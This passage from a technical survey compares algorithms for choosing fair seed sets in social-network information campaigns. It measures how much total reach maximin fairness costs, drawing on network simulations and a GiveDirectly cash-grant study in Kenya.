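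The lists can be merged in two ways. Uniform selection takes the first person from each list, then the second from each, and so on, skipping anyone already chosen. If too few seeds remain to complete a round, it chooses among the candidates by their effect on the lowest rate. Greedy selection across lists compares the next unused person on each list and adds the one who raises the lowest rate most.

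With m groups, uniform selection guarantees about (1/m)(1 − 1/e − ε) of the best minimum on any network. For example, with two groups and ten seeds, it uses at least the first five people on each group's list. Because of diminishing returns, those five give their group at least half the benefit of the full list of ten. The guarantee is about 32%, less a small error, and drops to 13% with five groups. It doesn't depend on having thousands of seeds, which makes it the only one of these guarantees that is much use to a small programme.

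Greedy selection across lists guarantees 1 − 1/e − ε, but only when no links connect the groups. Rui and colleagues also do not describe how to break ties between candidates, which can matter. With three unconnected groups, any first seed leaves two groups at zero and any second seed leaves at least one there, so the minimum is zero for every candidate. A program that breaks ties by taking the first list would keep choosing from it until the budget ran out. A planner can prevent this by breaking ties in favour of the group with the lowest rate.

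In the tests, greedy selection across lists usually found the highest minimum, and ran quickly. The table gives running times for 50 seeds unless otherwise noted. "Greedy on the minimum" is the ordinary one-person-at-a-time method, applied to the lowest rate.

| Network | Nodes | Ties | Greedy on the minimum | LP-Greedy | Lists, uniform | Lists, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antelope Valley (simulated) | 500 | 1,700 | 4 seconds | 71 minutes | 0.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
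| Proteins | 43,500 | 162,100 | 10 minutes | 39 minutes | 44 seconds | 2 minutes |
| UC Santa Cruz Facebook, by gender | 8,900 | 224,500 | 20 minutes | No result after three days (10 seeds) | 1.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Gowalla (location sharing) | 196,600 | 950,300 | 49 minutes | 28 hours (10 seeds) | 2.6 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Twitch (streaming) | 168,100 | 6,797,600 | 14 hours | No result | 44 minutes | 45 minutes |

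The number of ties per person matters as well as the number of people. LP-Greedy handled the sparse protein network but not the much smaller Facebook network, where the average user has about 50 ties.

Uniform selection did worst on the Facebook networks of two universities, where its guarantee might have seemed most reassuring. Rui and colleagues divided the users into students and a much smaller group of faculty, and uniform selection achieved a lower minimum than an algorithm that maximised the total. A planner can keep the guarantee by running both merging rules and choosing the better set, since that set is never worse than the uniform one.

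### When every person is a group

The list method needs more seeds than groups, so it doesn't help to raise the lowest individual chance. Fish and colleagues tested several heuristics, methods that tend to work but have no guarantee. The most successful, Myopic, estimates everyone's chance of hearing by simulation and makes the person with the lowest chance the next seed. Another, Gonzalez, avoids simulation by choosing the person furthest from the existing seeds. Both can perform exponentially badly as the network grows. For instance, if two people are at the ends of separate long chains, Myopic places its last seed on one of them and doesn't improve the other's chance, although a seed where the chains meet would have helped both.

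Myopic is also slow, because it simulates the spread again after every seed. Windham and colleagues designed ten faster heuristics and compared them with Myopic on 174 networks, 44 of them social and the rest from areas such as biology and transport. To make the networks comparable, they set each one's passing probability so that a single random seed would reach 20%, 50% or 80% of the network. They measured how much each extra seed raised the lowest chance on average, over budgets of one to ten seeds.

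Myopic had the best average in the middle setting, but other methods matched or beat it on many networks. Gonzalez tended to do best where people had very few ties. Where people had many ties, seeding the best-connected neighbour of the person with the fewest ties worked well. Myopic often picks people so far out on the edge of the network that seeding them helps nobody else, whereas a well-connected neighbour can pass the message to several poorly placed people.

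Windham and colleagues then trained a classifier to choose among five fast heuristics from a network's basic features. In the middle setting, it ran about 76 times as fast as Myopic and was 20% less effective on average. The difference in effectiveness varied widely across networks, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, and the classifier's choice did better than Myopic on about a fifth of them. On networks of 34,000 and 87,000 people, even the slowest of the five fast heuristics they tested took about a hundredth of the time Myopic took.

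Windham and colleagues' results also qualify Fish and colleagues' finding that Myopic works well. Fish and colleagues always started from the person with the most ties. Windham and colleagues, who started from a random person instead, found that starting from the best-connected person gave a substantial advantage, so Myopic's later choices explain only part of its good results. A planner has no reason to give up this advantage and can try both starts.

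More recent heuristics may improve on these. In *Reachability-Aware Fair Influence Maximization*, Ma, Egger and colleagues (2024) report that, on difficult networks, the lowest chance of being reached was up to about four times as high as with earlier methods. They also found that no method was best in every case.

### Lotteries over seed sets

All the methods so far produce one fixed set of seeds, but Becker and colleagues let the planner draw the set at random. Their simplest example has one seed and two people, each of whom passes the message to the other with probability 1/2. If the seed is fixed, the other person has a 1/2 chance of getting the message. If the planner tosses a coin to choose the seed, each person has a 1/2 chance of being chosen and a further 1/4 chance of hearing from the other, so the lowest chance rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

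The 3/4 is each person's chance of getting the message ex ante, before the coin toss. Ex post, once the planner knows the seed, one person is certain to get the message and the other has a chance of 1/2, as with a fixed choice. If a programme sends a new message every month and tosses the coin each time, these differences average out. With a single landslide warning they don't, and the person who loses the toss is no better off than if the planner had simply chosen the other person, except for knowing that they had an equal chance of being the seed.

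To get the full benefit, the planner has to assign probabilities to whole seed sets. If the planner tossed a separate coin for each of the two people, there would still be one seed on average. But a quarter of the time there would be none, and each person's chance would be only 5/8. Becker and colleagues study both kinds of lottery. They limit the number of seeds only on average, but their results for lotteries over sets also hold when every set must contain exactly k people, as in a programme with k training places.

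Lotteries also bring back the guarantee of about 1 − 1/e, apart from a small error due to simulation, even if there are more groups than seeds. The method runs roughly as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Find a seed set that makes the weighted sum of the groups' rates as high as possible. This sum is submodular, so greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best value.
3. Raise the weights of groups that the set served badly, relative to the others, and return to step 2.
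4. After many rounds, draw one of the sets at random.

Suppose the best lottery gives every group an expected rate of at least 30%. The weighted average of the rates under that lottery is then at least 30% whatever the weights, so at least one set in the lottery has a weighted average of at least 30%. The set from step 2 therefore has a weighted average of at least 19%. A group that keeps falling below this gains weight until the algorithm finds sets that serve it, so no group's average over all the rounds is far below 19%.

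Choosing the seed set by lottery avoids the earlier hardness results because no single set has to reach every group. If three people have no ties and the programme has one seed, any fixed choice leaves two people with no chance of being reached, so the minimum is zero. An equal lottery raises it to one third. Finding the best lottery is still NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm would imply P = NP.

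In Becker and colleagues' experiments, the lotteries' ex ante minimums were higher than the minimums of the fixed sets that other algorithms chose. More surprisingly, individual sets drawn from the lotteries were often as good as those fixed sets, or better. A planner who needs one fixed set could therefore draw several and keep the one with the highest minimum. But this gives up the ex ante guarantee, because choosing among the draws changes each set's chance of being used.

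### Choosing a method and checking its answer

With a few groups and more seeds than groups, greedy selection across lists is the natural first choice for networks of a few hundred to a few hundred thousand people. On a network of a few hundred people, running Saturate and LP-Greedy takes little compute, so a planner can also run both and keep whichever set has the highest minimum. LP-Greedy becomes impractical on dense networks of several thousand people. If groups outnumber seeds, a lottery is the only option with a useful guarantee. A planner who can't use a lottery has to rely on heuristics, using Myopic on networks small enough for repeated simulation and the faster methods on larger ones.

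The problem is much easier if benefits stop at direct neighbours and add up, as in Du and colleagues' main model. A seed's contribution to each group then doesn't depend on the other seeds, so the planner can calculate all contributions in one pass through the network. Cash grants and other direct aid often have the same structure.

Whatever the method, the planner should also run ordinary greedy selection for the total and compare the two sets' lowest rates. Every seed set is a candidate under maximin, so if the total-maximising set has the higher minimum, the maximin method hasn't found the best set. This happened to Tsang and colleagues when they grouped the Antelope Valley networks by gender, and to uniform selection on the university networks. The planner can then use the total-maximising set, or start from it and try replacing one seed at a time.

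Passing this comparison doesn't prove that a set is good, since both could be poor. LP-Greedy's linear program provides a stronger check. Spaeh and Miyauchi show that, for any seed set S the planner puts into it, its value without the extra factor of ten is never below the best possible minimum. The planner can therefore try several sets and keep the lowest value as an upper limit. If the limit is 20% and the chosen seeds achieve 16%, they achieve at least 80% of the best possible minimum. In the organisers example, the program gives a limit of 100% with no seeds in place, which would cast doubt on the go-betweens' 2%. A large gap doesn't prove that the chosen seeds are poor, however, because the limit can be well above anything achievable.

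Both checks depend on accurate estimates. Adding a seed can never lower anyone's true chance of hearing, so if the lowest chance appears to fall as seeds are added, the planner has run too few simulations. Windham and colleagues saw this on their two largest networks with 1,000 simulations and increased the number to 10,000. Small chances take the most simulations to estimate. If someone's chance is 0.001, the probability that they hear in none of 1,000 simulations is more than a third, and the algorithm will then treat them as unreachable. Evaluating the final seed sets on new simulations also helps, because a set that won on the original ones may have won partly by luck.

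## What maximin costs in seeding: worst cases and measured losses

A maximin seed set can reach fewer people than a set chosen to maximise total reach. On networks built as worst cases, it misses nearly everyone the other set would have reached. In simulations of more ordinary networks, the loss has ranged from almost nothing to more than 40%, partly because the networks differ and partly because the papers measured the loss differently.

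### Ratios, percentages and baselines

Write F* for the largest expected total that k seeds can achieve, and F_M for the total under the maximin plan. Tsang and colleagues report the price of fairness as the ratio r = F*/F_M. The percentage used here is the share of the best total that the maximin plan loses:

$$\text{price of fairness}=1-\frac{F_M}{F^*}=1-\frac{1}{r}$$

The ratios divide the number of people the best plan reaches by the number the maximin plan reaches. A ratio of 1.15 is therefore a loss of 13%, and a ratio of 1.4 is a loss of 29%, not 40%. *Fair Influence Maximization* reports percentage losses instead, so a 40% loss there corresponds to a ratio of about 1.67.

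Both versions require the best possible total, which is impractical to compute except on small networks, so researchers use the total that a good algorithm finds. *Fair Influence Maximization* uses ordinary greedy selection, and Rui and colleagues use IMM, a fast variant. If the algorithm misses the best plan, the measured loss is too low. Suppose the best plan would reach 100 people, greedy selection finds a plan that reaches 95, and the maximin plan reaches 85. The true loss is 15%, but the measured loss is about 11%.

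One result from Rui and colleagues shows this error directly. On a Facebook network from the University of California, Santa Cruz, divided into students and faculty, their maximin method with ten seeds had a price of fairness of −0.35%, meaning it reached slightly more people than the seeds IMM chose to maximise total reach. Unless the difference was simulation noise, IMM hadn't found the best seeds for total reach.

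The algorithm that finds the maximin plan is also imperfect, which can inflate the measured loss. On a network of 43,500 proteins with ten seeds, Rui and colleagues measured a loss of 35% with greedy selection on the lowest rate. Their own method, greedy selection across lists, had a loss of 22% and achieved a higher minimum. More than a third of the 35% loss therefore came from the weaker algorithm rather than from maximin itself.

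### A network where maximin loses almost everything

Tsang and colleagues prove that the ratio has no upper limit, so the percentage loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Their proof uses the network from the earlier example about diversity constraints. A popular person has 1,000 contacts, who know nobody else, and Xavier and Yasmin know only each other. There is one seed, and each attempt to pass on the message succeeds with probability 0.1. This time, one group contains only Xavier, and the other contains the remaining 1,002 people.

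| Seed | Xavier's group | Everyone else | Lowest rate | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular person | 0% | 10.1% | 0% | 101 |
| Yasmin | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Xavier | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.1 |

Seeding the popular person reaches that person and, on average, 100 of the contacts, but no one in Xavier's group. Seeding Yasmin gives Xavier a 10% chance of hearing. In the other group it reaches only Yasmin, one of 1,002 people, so the lower of the two groups' rates is 0.1%. Seeding Xavier makes the lower rate smaller still, because Yasmin then has only a 10% chance of hearing. Maximin therefore selects Yasmin, and the expected total reached falls from 101 to 1.1, a loss of 98.9%.

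This counts as helping the worst-off because maximin compares only the lowest rate in each plan, whichever group has it, and 0.1% is higher than zero. That holds even though the large group is now the worst-off, with a hundredth of its previous rate. Maximin also ignores how chances are distributed within the large group. Each of the 1,000 contacts goes from a 10% chance to none, which is the position Xavier was in before.

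The general formula for the ratio is

$$r=\frac{1+ps}{1+p}$$

where s is the number of contacts and p is the passing probability. With p at 0.1, the price is 45% for ten contacts, 90% for 100 and 98.9% for 1,000. Adding contacts makes the popular person more valuable for the total without making Xavier any easier to reach.

The result depends heavily on having only one seed. With two, maximin seeds the popular person and Xavier. Everyone else then has about a 10% chance of being reached, and the expected total of 102.1 is the highest that any two seeds can achieve, so maximin loses nothing. With one seed, the loss would also be zero if every person were a separate group and the planner broke ties by the total. Any choice of seed would leave somebody with no chance, so all choices would tie under maximin, and the planner would choose the popular person.

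Tsang and colleagues say that the price of fairness is also unbounded under diversity constraints. Their example with separate groups doesn't establish this, because it uses a star with s outer members and requires a passing probability below 1/s, which keeps the loss below a third. Their example with overlapping groups, in which Xavier belongs to both groups, does support the claim.

### Lotteries and badly broken ties

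A lottery would avoid most of the loss in the Xavier example. If the planner seeds the popular person with probability 0.91 and Xavier otherwise, both groups have an expected rate of about 9%. The expected total is about 92 people, so the loss is 9% instead of 98.9%.

Lotteries can greatly reduce total reach on other networks. Becker and colleagues construct a network in which half the people are isolated and the other half are one central person and that person's contacts. The central person always passes the message to the contacts, but nobody can pass it back. Each person is a separate group, and there is one seed. With 200 people, the central person and the 100 isolated people can hear the message only by being the seed. The fairest lottery gives each of these 101 people an equal chance, just under 1%. It reaches about two people on average, while always seeding the central person reaches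 100, so the lottery loses 98% of the achievable reach. With n people, always seeding the central person reaches (n + 2)/4 times as many people as the lottery does on average.

A maximin planner who had to choose a fixed seed on this network would lose no total reach. Every fixed choice leaves some isolated person with a zero chance of being reached, so all choices tie and the planner can seed the central person. A lottery can raise the minimum chance from zero to 1%, so maximin requires it, even though it reaches 98 fewer people on average.

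Becker and colleagues also prove that the ratio is never more than n/k, so the price is never more than 1 − k/n. This is because no plan can reach more than n people, and a fair plan that uses all k seeds reaches at least those k. For five seeds among 200 people, the limit is 97.5%, which is too loose to be much use.

The same reasoning gives a tighter limit if the planner can estimate the best total. In the core-periphery simulation, the total-maximising plan reached about 20 people with five seeds. If 20 is close to the best possible, no plan that uses all five seeds can lose more than about 75% of that total.

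The n/k limit assumes that the planner picks the plan with the highest total among those that achieve the best minimum. Becker and colleagues call the loss under the worst of these plans the pessimistic price of fairness. In their example, there are two seeds, and the only group consists of one isolated person. The other n − 1 people belong to no group, but they all know each other and always pass messages on. Seeding only the isolated person achieves a minimum of 100%, so an algorithm that stops there has satisfied maximin. With 200 people, it has reached one person, when giving the second seed to anyone else would have reached all 200.

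This could happen in practice if some people leave the demographic questions on a form blank and the programme doesn't assign them to any group. Putting them in an "unknown" group would protect them, as would having the algorithm use any remaining seeds to increase the total.

### Losses among young people experiencing homelessness

The losses measured so far come from simulations. Researchers take a recorded or artificial network, choose seeds under each objective, and simulate the spread using an assumed probability that a message passes from one person to the next. They usually score the seeds with the same spread model that the algorithms used to choose them. The results are best read as estimates of how much total reach is lost under maximin if the network and the spread model are right.

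Tsang and colleagues ran this comparison on their four networks of homeless young people, grouping them by birth sex, gender identity, race and sexual orientation in turn. The ratios were between 1.05 and 1.15, or losses of about 5% to 13%, and the losses were larger under maximin than under diversity constraints. For race and birth sex together, the loss was about 12% under maximin and about 7% under diversity constraints.

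In the artificial Antelope Valley networks, people are more likely to know others with similar attributes. With 25 seeds, the loss from maximin was largest when the groups were regions (more than 28%, compared with less than 17% for the other attributes).

*Fair Influence Maximization* reports similar losses for a planned suicide-prevention programme. It used six other networks of homeless young people, each with 124 to 296 members, and grouped the members by race. The table gives averages over the six networks. The gap is the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest group outcome rates. The parameter α sets inequality aversion, and more negative values come closer to leximin.

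| Objective | Gap, 5 seeds | Price, 5 seeds | Gap, 30 seeds | Price, 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12.5 | 0% | 15.7 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness (α = 0) | 8.5 | 3.4% | 4.3 | 2.9% |
| α = −5 | 4.8 | 6.9% | 2.4 | 3.9% |
| Diversity constraints | 8.2 | 14.4% | 8.2 | 12.7% |
| Maximin | 3.5 | 16.6% | 2.0 | 10.8% |

With 30 seeds, setting α to −5 reduced the gap almost as much as maximin did, with little more than a third of the loss in total reach. Some of that difference may again be due to the algorithms, because the researchers used Tsang and colleagues' method for maximin and diversity constraints, and greedy selection for the other fairness rules. Diversity constraints lost more reach than α = −5 and also left a much wider gap, which would be surprising if both methods had found their best plans. The loss reported for maximin in this table is therefore probably somewhat too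 high.

These percentages also count the seeds as people reached. The seeds are reached under any objective, so the loss looks smaller when they make up much of the total. With 20 seeds, the total-maximising plan reached about 28% of the young people, and the seeds alone were about 12% of an average network. Maximin's 10.5% loss was about three of those 28 percentage points. Compared with only the roughly 17 points that came from people passing the message on, the loss was nearer 18%. The 18% figure is more relevant to a programme that values training peer leaders mainly for what they pass on.

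### Sitka

*Fair Influence Maximization* reports a much larger loss for landslide preparedness in Sitka, Alaska, where maximin reduced the total by more than 40%. The researchers divided 5,940 residents by age, politics and how long they had lived in the town into 16 groups of 112 to 693 people. Budgets ranged from 2% to 10% of the population, or about 120 to 590 seeds, and each attempt to pass on the message succeeded with probability 0.25.

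Softer rules reached more people but left a wider gap between the best-off and worst-off groups. The size of this tradeoff depended on α. With the smallest gap, about 4 percentage points, the rule reached 36% fewer people than was possible. With the largest gap, 26 points, it reached 5% fewer.

The network behind these figures is mostly guesswork, because nobody recorded who knows whom in Sitka. The researchers interviewed 14 residents about the town's cliques and isolated groups, used the answers to estimate the probability of a tie for each pair of groups, and checked these estimates with several of the interviewees. They then generated 20 random networks from the probabilities and averaged the results. Voter records and an economic survey helped with group sizes, but age, occupation and length of stay required further assumptions. The 40% is therefore the loss maximin could cause in a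 town with groups as unequally connected as the interviews suggested, not a loss measured on Sitka's actual network.

The Sitka results also include the gap between groups, which maximin isn't designed to reduce. In an example from the paper's appendix, there are two groups of 11 people and one of 22. One possible seed reaches five people in the first group, four in the second and none in the third. Another reaches six, one and one. Maximin selects the second seed because it raises the lowest share reached in any group from zero to 4.5%. The total reached falls from nine people to eight, a loss of 11%, and the gap between the highest and lowest shares grows from 45 to 50 percentage points. A planner who uses maximin should therefore check both how much the lowest share has risen and how the gap has changed.

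### Seven larger networks

Rui and colleagues tested networks with up to 196,600 members and found that maximin usually reduced total welfare very little. The losses below are for greedy selection across lists, which generally lost the least of the methods they compared.

| Network and grouping | Smallest group | Ties between groups | Price, 10 seeds | Price, 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins, by category | 3% | 34% | 21.9% | 14.7% |
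| Enzymes, by category | 2% | 33% | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| Antelope Valley, by gender | 49% | 19% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Vermont Facebook, by role | 12% | 12% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Vermont Facebook, by grade | 40% | 25% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Santa Cruz Facebook, by role | 10% | 11% | −0.35% | 1.7% |
| Santa Cruz Facebook, by gender | 45% | 50% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Gowalla, by check-in records | 46% | 42% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
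| Twitch, by age | 47% | 45% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The two largest losses come from biological networks. These are useful examples of networks with a tiny group, but nobody would run an information campaign in them, so the 22% loss for proteins is a poor guide to what a health programme should expect. Among the networks of people, the largest loss was about 4%.

A small loss in total welfare may mean only that maximin changed little. On the large networks with two groups of roughly equal size, all the methods that Rui and colleagues tested, including the one that maximised the total, achieved similar minimums. This is largely why maximin lost almost none of the total there. On the protein and enzyme networks, the seeds that maximised the total served the smallest group badly, so maximin had more to correct and could lose more of the total.

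The Antelope Valley row also shows how much the loss depends on the set-up. Tsang and colleagues gave only an upper limit of 17% for gender, while Rui and colleagues measured 2% to 4%. These results don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different algorithms, numbers of seeds and passing probabilities.

Becker and colleagues tested lotteries on another set of networks and found at most a small loss in total reach, compared with 98% in their worst case. On a sample of 3,000 YouTube users divided into 1,575 groups, the lottery reached almost as many people as the total-maximising algorithm and gave the worst-off group a much better expected rate. The total-maximising algorithm had a larger advantage on two networks of physicists who had co-written papers. When the researchers divided the physicists into groups of about ten, the lottery gave every group a chance of hearing,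 which no fixed seed set did.

### What makes the price high or low

The loss from maximin depends mainly on how many more people a seed informs in one group than in another. In the 12-seed example, a seed informed four people in A but only one in B, and maximin informed 50% fewer people than the best plan for the total. If a seed in B also informed four people, maximin would put eight seeds in A and four in B, and would inform 40% of each group. That plan informs 48 people, the same number as the best plan for the total, even though B is still half the size of A.

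*Fair Influence Maximization* tests this with three simulated groups of 100 people and 30 seeds. Members of the first group had about six ties within their group, and those in the second had three. The researchers gradually raised the number of ties per member in the third group from zero to six. The price of fairness fell until the third group was about as well connected as the second, then rose as the third became better connected and left the second as the worst connected. Connectedness affected the price by up to 25%.

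In a separate simulation, the researchers increased the size of one of two groups from 100 to 900 people, and the loss from maximin changed by less than 4%. They conclude that connectedness matters more than group size. That is plausible, but the two simulations are hard to compare because the second used much sparser networks. When both groups had 100 people, the average person had only 0.6 ties, so nearly everyone who heard the message was a seed and there was little spread to lose. Enlarging one group also gave its members more ties than members of the other, so the simulation didn't isolate the effect of size.

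Size matters more when a group is very small. A seed in a group of four can inform at most four of its members, however well they know each other, and Xavier's group of one is the extreme case. If nobody in the group has ties outside it, a planner who seeds it gives up any larger spread the seed could have started elsewhere. This may explain part of the large losses in total spread on the protein and enzyme networks, whose smallest groups made up only 2% to 3% of the total.

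Ties between groups can eliminate the welfare loss from maximin, as in the version of the 12-seed example where each seed in A also informs one person in B. But a high overall share of ties between groups isn't enough. A third of the ties in the protein network crossed between groups, more than in either Facebook network divided by role, yet its loss was far larger. The protein network had two large groups and one tiny one, so most of the crossing ties may have connected the large groups to each other. A planner should therefore count the ties that lead into the worst-off group from people who would make good seeds for everyone else.

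Maximin usually causes a smaller loss in total welfare when there are more seeds. The loss fell as the budget grew in Sitka, on the protein and enzyme networks and, for the most part, among the homeless young people. The first few seeds bring the largest gains, so diverting one of them to a poorly connected group reduces the total more than diverting a later seed, which would add less wherever it went. On the Vermont Facebook network divided by grade, however, the loss rose from 0.2% with ten seeds to 1.3% with 50, although it stayed small.

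The total reach lost by using maximin also depends on how easily the message spreads, and the loss can be small at both extremes. If people almost never pass the message on, a plan reaches few people beyond its seeds, so all plans with the same number of seeds have nearly the same total reach. If people nearly always pass it on and the network is well connected, almost everyone hears it whoever the seeds are. Becker and colleagues saw something close to the second case in a dense email network from a European research institution, with 1,005 people and more than 25,000 links. All the algorithms they tested there reached almost the same number of people, and with small budgets so did random seeding. A planner who is unsure of the passing probability should calculate the loss for several values, because a small loss at one value doesn't guarantee the same at another.

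### When more diverse seeds reach more people

Many programmes don't know the whole network and can't run an algorithm that maximises total reach, so they choose the people with the most ties as seeds. Choosing seeds more evenly across groups can increase total reach compared with this simpler rule, as well as help the minority. Ana-Andreea Stoica, Jessy Xinyi Han and Augustin Chaintreau prove a condition under which this happens in *Seeding Network Influence in Biased Networks and the Benefits of Diversity* (2020).

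In their model, people join a network one at a time and tend to form ties with those who already have many and with members of their own group. As the network grows, the majority gets a disproportionate share of the best-connected positions. A planner who seeds everyone above a fixed number of ties will then choose few people from the minority.

Stoica (2020), in *Inequality in graph algorithms*, compares this rule with two alternatives that use the same number of seeds. Parity seeding sets a lower threshold for the minority, so that its share of the seeds matches its share of the population. This is the proportional quota. Diversity seeding sets the thresholds somewhere between the two. In a simulated network of about 53,000 people, 18.6% of them in the minority, the results depended on the size of the campaign:

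- With more than 9,118 seeds, diversity seeding reached more people than the single threshold, which still did better than parity seeding.
- With more than 11,286 seeds, parity seeding also overtook the single threshold, but diversity seeding remained the best of the three.

Diminishing returns explain this. After thousands of seeds, the next best-connected person is usually in the majority and has many friends who are already likely to hear. Someone in the minority with slightly fewer ties may have more friends who aren't already likely to hear. With only a few seeds, the best-connected people can still reach many new people, so passing over them reduces the total. *FairSNA* reverses this condition, applying it to budgets below a threshold, but Stoica's results show that the campaign has to be large enough.

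The condition also depends on the network. In Stoica's analysis, diversity seeding needs fewer seeds to gain an advantage when the two groups are closer in size, but parity seeding does not. Stoica, Han and Chaintreau checked their condition against data from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and report that real networks often meet it.

The price of fairness still cannot be negative when measured against the best possible total, because an algorithm that knew the whole network and maximised the total could choose the same diverse seeds. The rules Stoica compares adjust each group's share of the seeds rather than maximise the lowest rate, so a maximin plan could lower the total even where diversity seeding raises it. The campaigns that benefited were also very large. The lower threshold of 9,118 seeds is about 17% of that network, while five peer leaders among 200 people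 are 2.5%.

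## What maximin costs when aid goes directly to recipients

A cash grant or a kidney mainly benefits the person who gets it, so total welfare depends on how much each possible recipient would gain. If the poorest households gain most from a grant, giving them priority doesn't reduce the total. If they gain half as much as the households they displace, those grants produce half the benefit they otherwise would have.

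### The largest possible loss

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, worked out how much of the total a fairness rule can lose when n parties share a resource. A party can be a person or a group. The price of fairness is at most

$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\ \text{ under maximin},\qquad 1-\frac{2\sqrt n-1}{n}\ \text{ under proportional fairness}$$

| Parties | Limit under maximin | Limit under proportional fairness |
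|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 5 | 44% | 31% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

These limits depend on the following assumptions:

- Every party would get the same maximum benefit if the planner served only that party.
- The planner can mix any two plans, by dividing the budget or the time between them, or by drawing lots and counting expected benefits.
- The total is the plain sum of the parties' benefits, so a group of 1,000 people counts as one party.

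A mobile clinic that serves two villages shows where the 11% comes from. When it works in village A, it brings 100 units of benefit to A and 50 to B, because some people from B can travel there. When it works in B, it brings 100 units to B and none to A. Staying in A all the time gives the highest total, 150. Maximin puts the clinic in A two thirds of the time, which gives each village about 67 and a total of 133, or 11% less. Proportional fairness keeps the clinic in A all the time, so the total stays at 150.

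Suppose five groups of patients share three medical specialists, each available one day a week. Three groups each need a different specialist, and the other two, which have a more complex condition, need all three at once. A day of care is worth the same to every group. The total is highest, at three days of care, when the complex groups get none. Maximin gives every group a third of a day, for a total of 1⅔ days, 44% below the highest total. Proportional fairness gives the complex groups a fifth of a day each and the others three fifths each, for a total of 2.2 days, a loss of 27%. This is Bertsekas and Gallager's network again, with three links and two users who need all of them.

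Two later manuscripts refine these limits. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) notes that the maximin limit is exact when the parties' maximum benefits are equal, and derives exact limits for the other cases. According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), the earlier work had confirmed the proportional-fairness limit only when the number of parties is a square number, such as 4 or 9. For two parties, a direct calculation puts the largest possible loss under proportional fairness at about 7%, not 9%.

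The assumption of equal maximum benefits is the hardest to satisfy in aid programmes. In the 12-seed example, maximin lost 50% with only two groups, because the seeds could inform 48 people in A but only 12 in B. Without this assumption, the loss can approach 100%. If one recipient gains nine times as much from each dollar as another, maximin over gains gives nine tenths of the money to the one who gains less and loses 80% of the achievable total. A planner therefore has to find out how much different people gain from aid.

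### Cash grants in Kenya

The most detailed evidence comes from *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), which studied a programme in western Kenya run by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor households unconditional cash. The 2022 working-paper version describes the design. The researchers randomly selected villages to receive the programme. In those villages, every household with a thatched roof could get about $1,000, or three quarters of average annual household spending. The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households in villages with and without the programme, surveyed 9 to 31 months after the payments began or would have begun.

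The researchers predicted how poor each household would be without a grant and how much it would gain from one. They based the predictions on 16 facts that an official could easily collect, such as household size and whether the household owned livestock. They used a generalised random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, and each household's predictions came from a model trained without that household's own results. Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2017) had set out the outcomes and tests in *GE Effects of Cash Transfers* before anyone estimated the effects for this analysis.

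The researchers then compared giving grants to the poorest half of these households (those with the lowest predicted consumption, assets or income per person) with giving them to the half with the largest predicted gain. Chance alone would put 50% of the poorest half in the highest-gain half. The actual overlap was only 26% for consumption and for assets, and 45% for income.

The table shows the measured levels and gains in each half, in US dollars adjusted for local prices. Levels are per person without a grant, and gains are per household.

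| Outcome | Level, poorest half | Level, highest-gain half | Gain, poorest half | Gain, highest-gain half | Gain lost by serving the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption (yearly) | 503 | 911 | 247 | 405 | 39% |
| Assets | 53 | 336 | 154 | 188 | 18% |
| Income (yearly) | 170 | 323 | 79 | 94 | 16% |

Only the loss in consumption is reasonably well supported. A test found strong evidence that the model had identified real differences in consumption gains, but no such evidence for assets or income. Even for consumption, the researchers' preferred 95% interval for the difference runs from $268 in favour of the highest-gain half to $31 in favour of the poorest.

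Much of the difference in gains comes from household size. When the researchers grouped households by consumption, the poorest half had three members on average and the highest-gain half had six. Widows made up 36% of respondents in the poorest half and 12% in the highest-gain half. Every household got the same amount of money, so a grant in the poorest half raised consumption by roughly $80 per person, compared with less than $70 in the highest-gain half. The gain per household was still larger in the highest-gain half because each grant there reached twice as many people.

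The result also depends on which outcome the planner measures. The poorest half gained as much as the highest-gain half on an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people had skipped meals. But the highest-gain half gained almost twice as much in total household spending on food.

### How this relates to maximin

Serving the poorest half is the same as applying leximin to households' final levels, as long as every grant is the same size, no household gets two, and every recipient gains something. Moving a grant from one household to a poorer one that has none raises the lower of their two final levels, so the move is better under leximin, however small the gain. Plain maximin doesn't determine who gets most of the grants. If the poorest household would still be the poorest after its grant, the minimum is the same whoever gets the rest.

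Leximin over gains selects the highest-gain half instead. As in Harsanyi's antibiotic example, the lowest gain is zero under every plan, so leximin compares the gains of the households that get a grant. Choosing the households with the largest gains also maximises total welfare. When each household can have only one grant and the planner doesn't use a lottery, leximin therefore loses total welfare only because it compares final levels instead of gains.

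### How much inequality aversion it takes

A planner doesn't have to choose between the two halves. Haushofer and colleagues also worked out which households a planner would serve under different degrees of inequality aversion. They gave a person with consumption y the welfare value

$$W(y)=\frac{1-e^{-\lambda y}}{\lambda}$$

and selected the half of households whose grants would add most to total welfare. The parameter λ measures inequality aversion. At zero, the planner maximises total consumption, and as λ rises, the choice approaches leximin over final levels. An extra dollar for someone with consumption y adds e^(−λy) to welfare. The second column of the table uses this to compare a dollar for someone at $503, the poorest half's average, with a dollar for someone at $911, the average in the highest-gain half. The other columns give results from the published version of the study.

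| λ | Value of a dollar at $503 relative to $911 | Chosen households in the poorest half | Chosen households in the highest-gain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 455 | 96% | 29% |

The shares in each row add up to more than 100% because some households are in both halves. In a separate calculation with logarithmic welfare, the function that proportional fairness maximises, 43% of the chosen households were in the poorest half and 78% in the highest-gain half.

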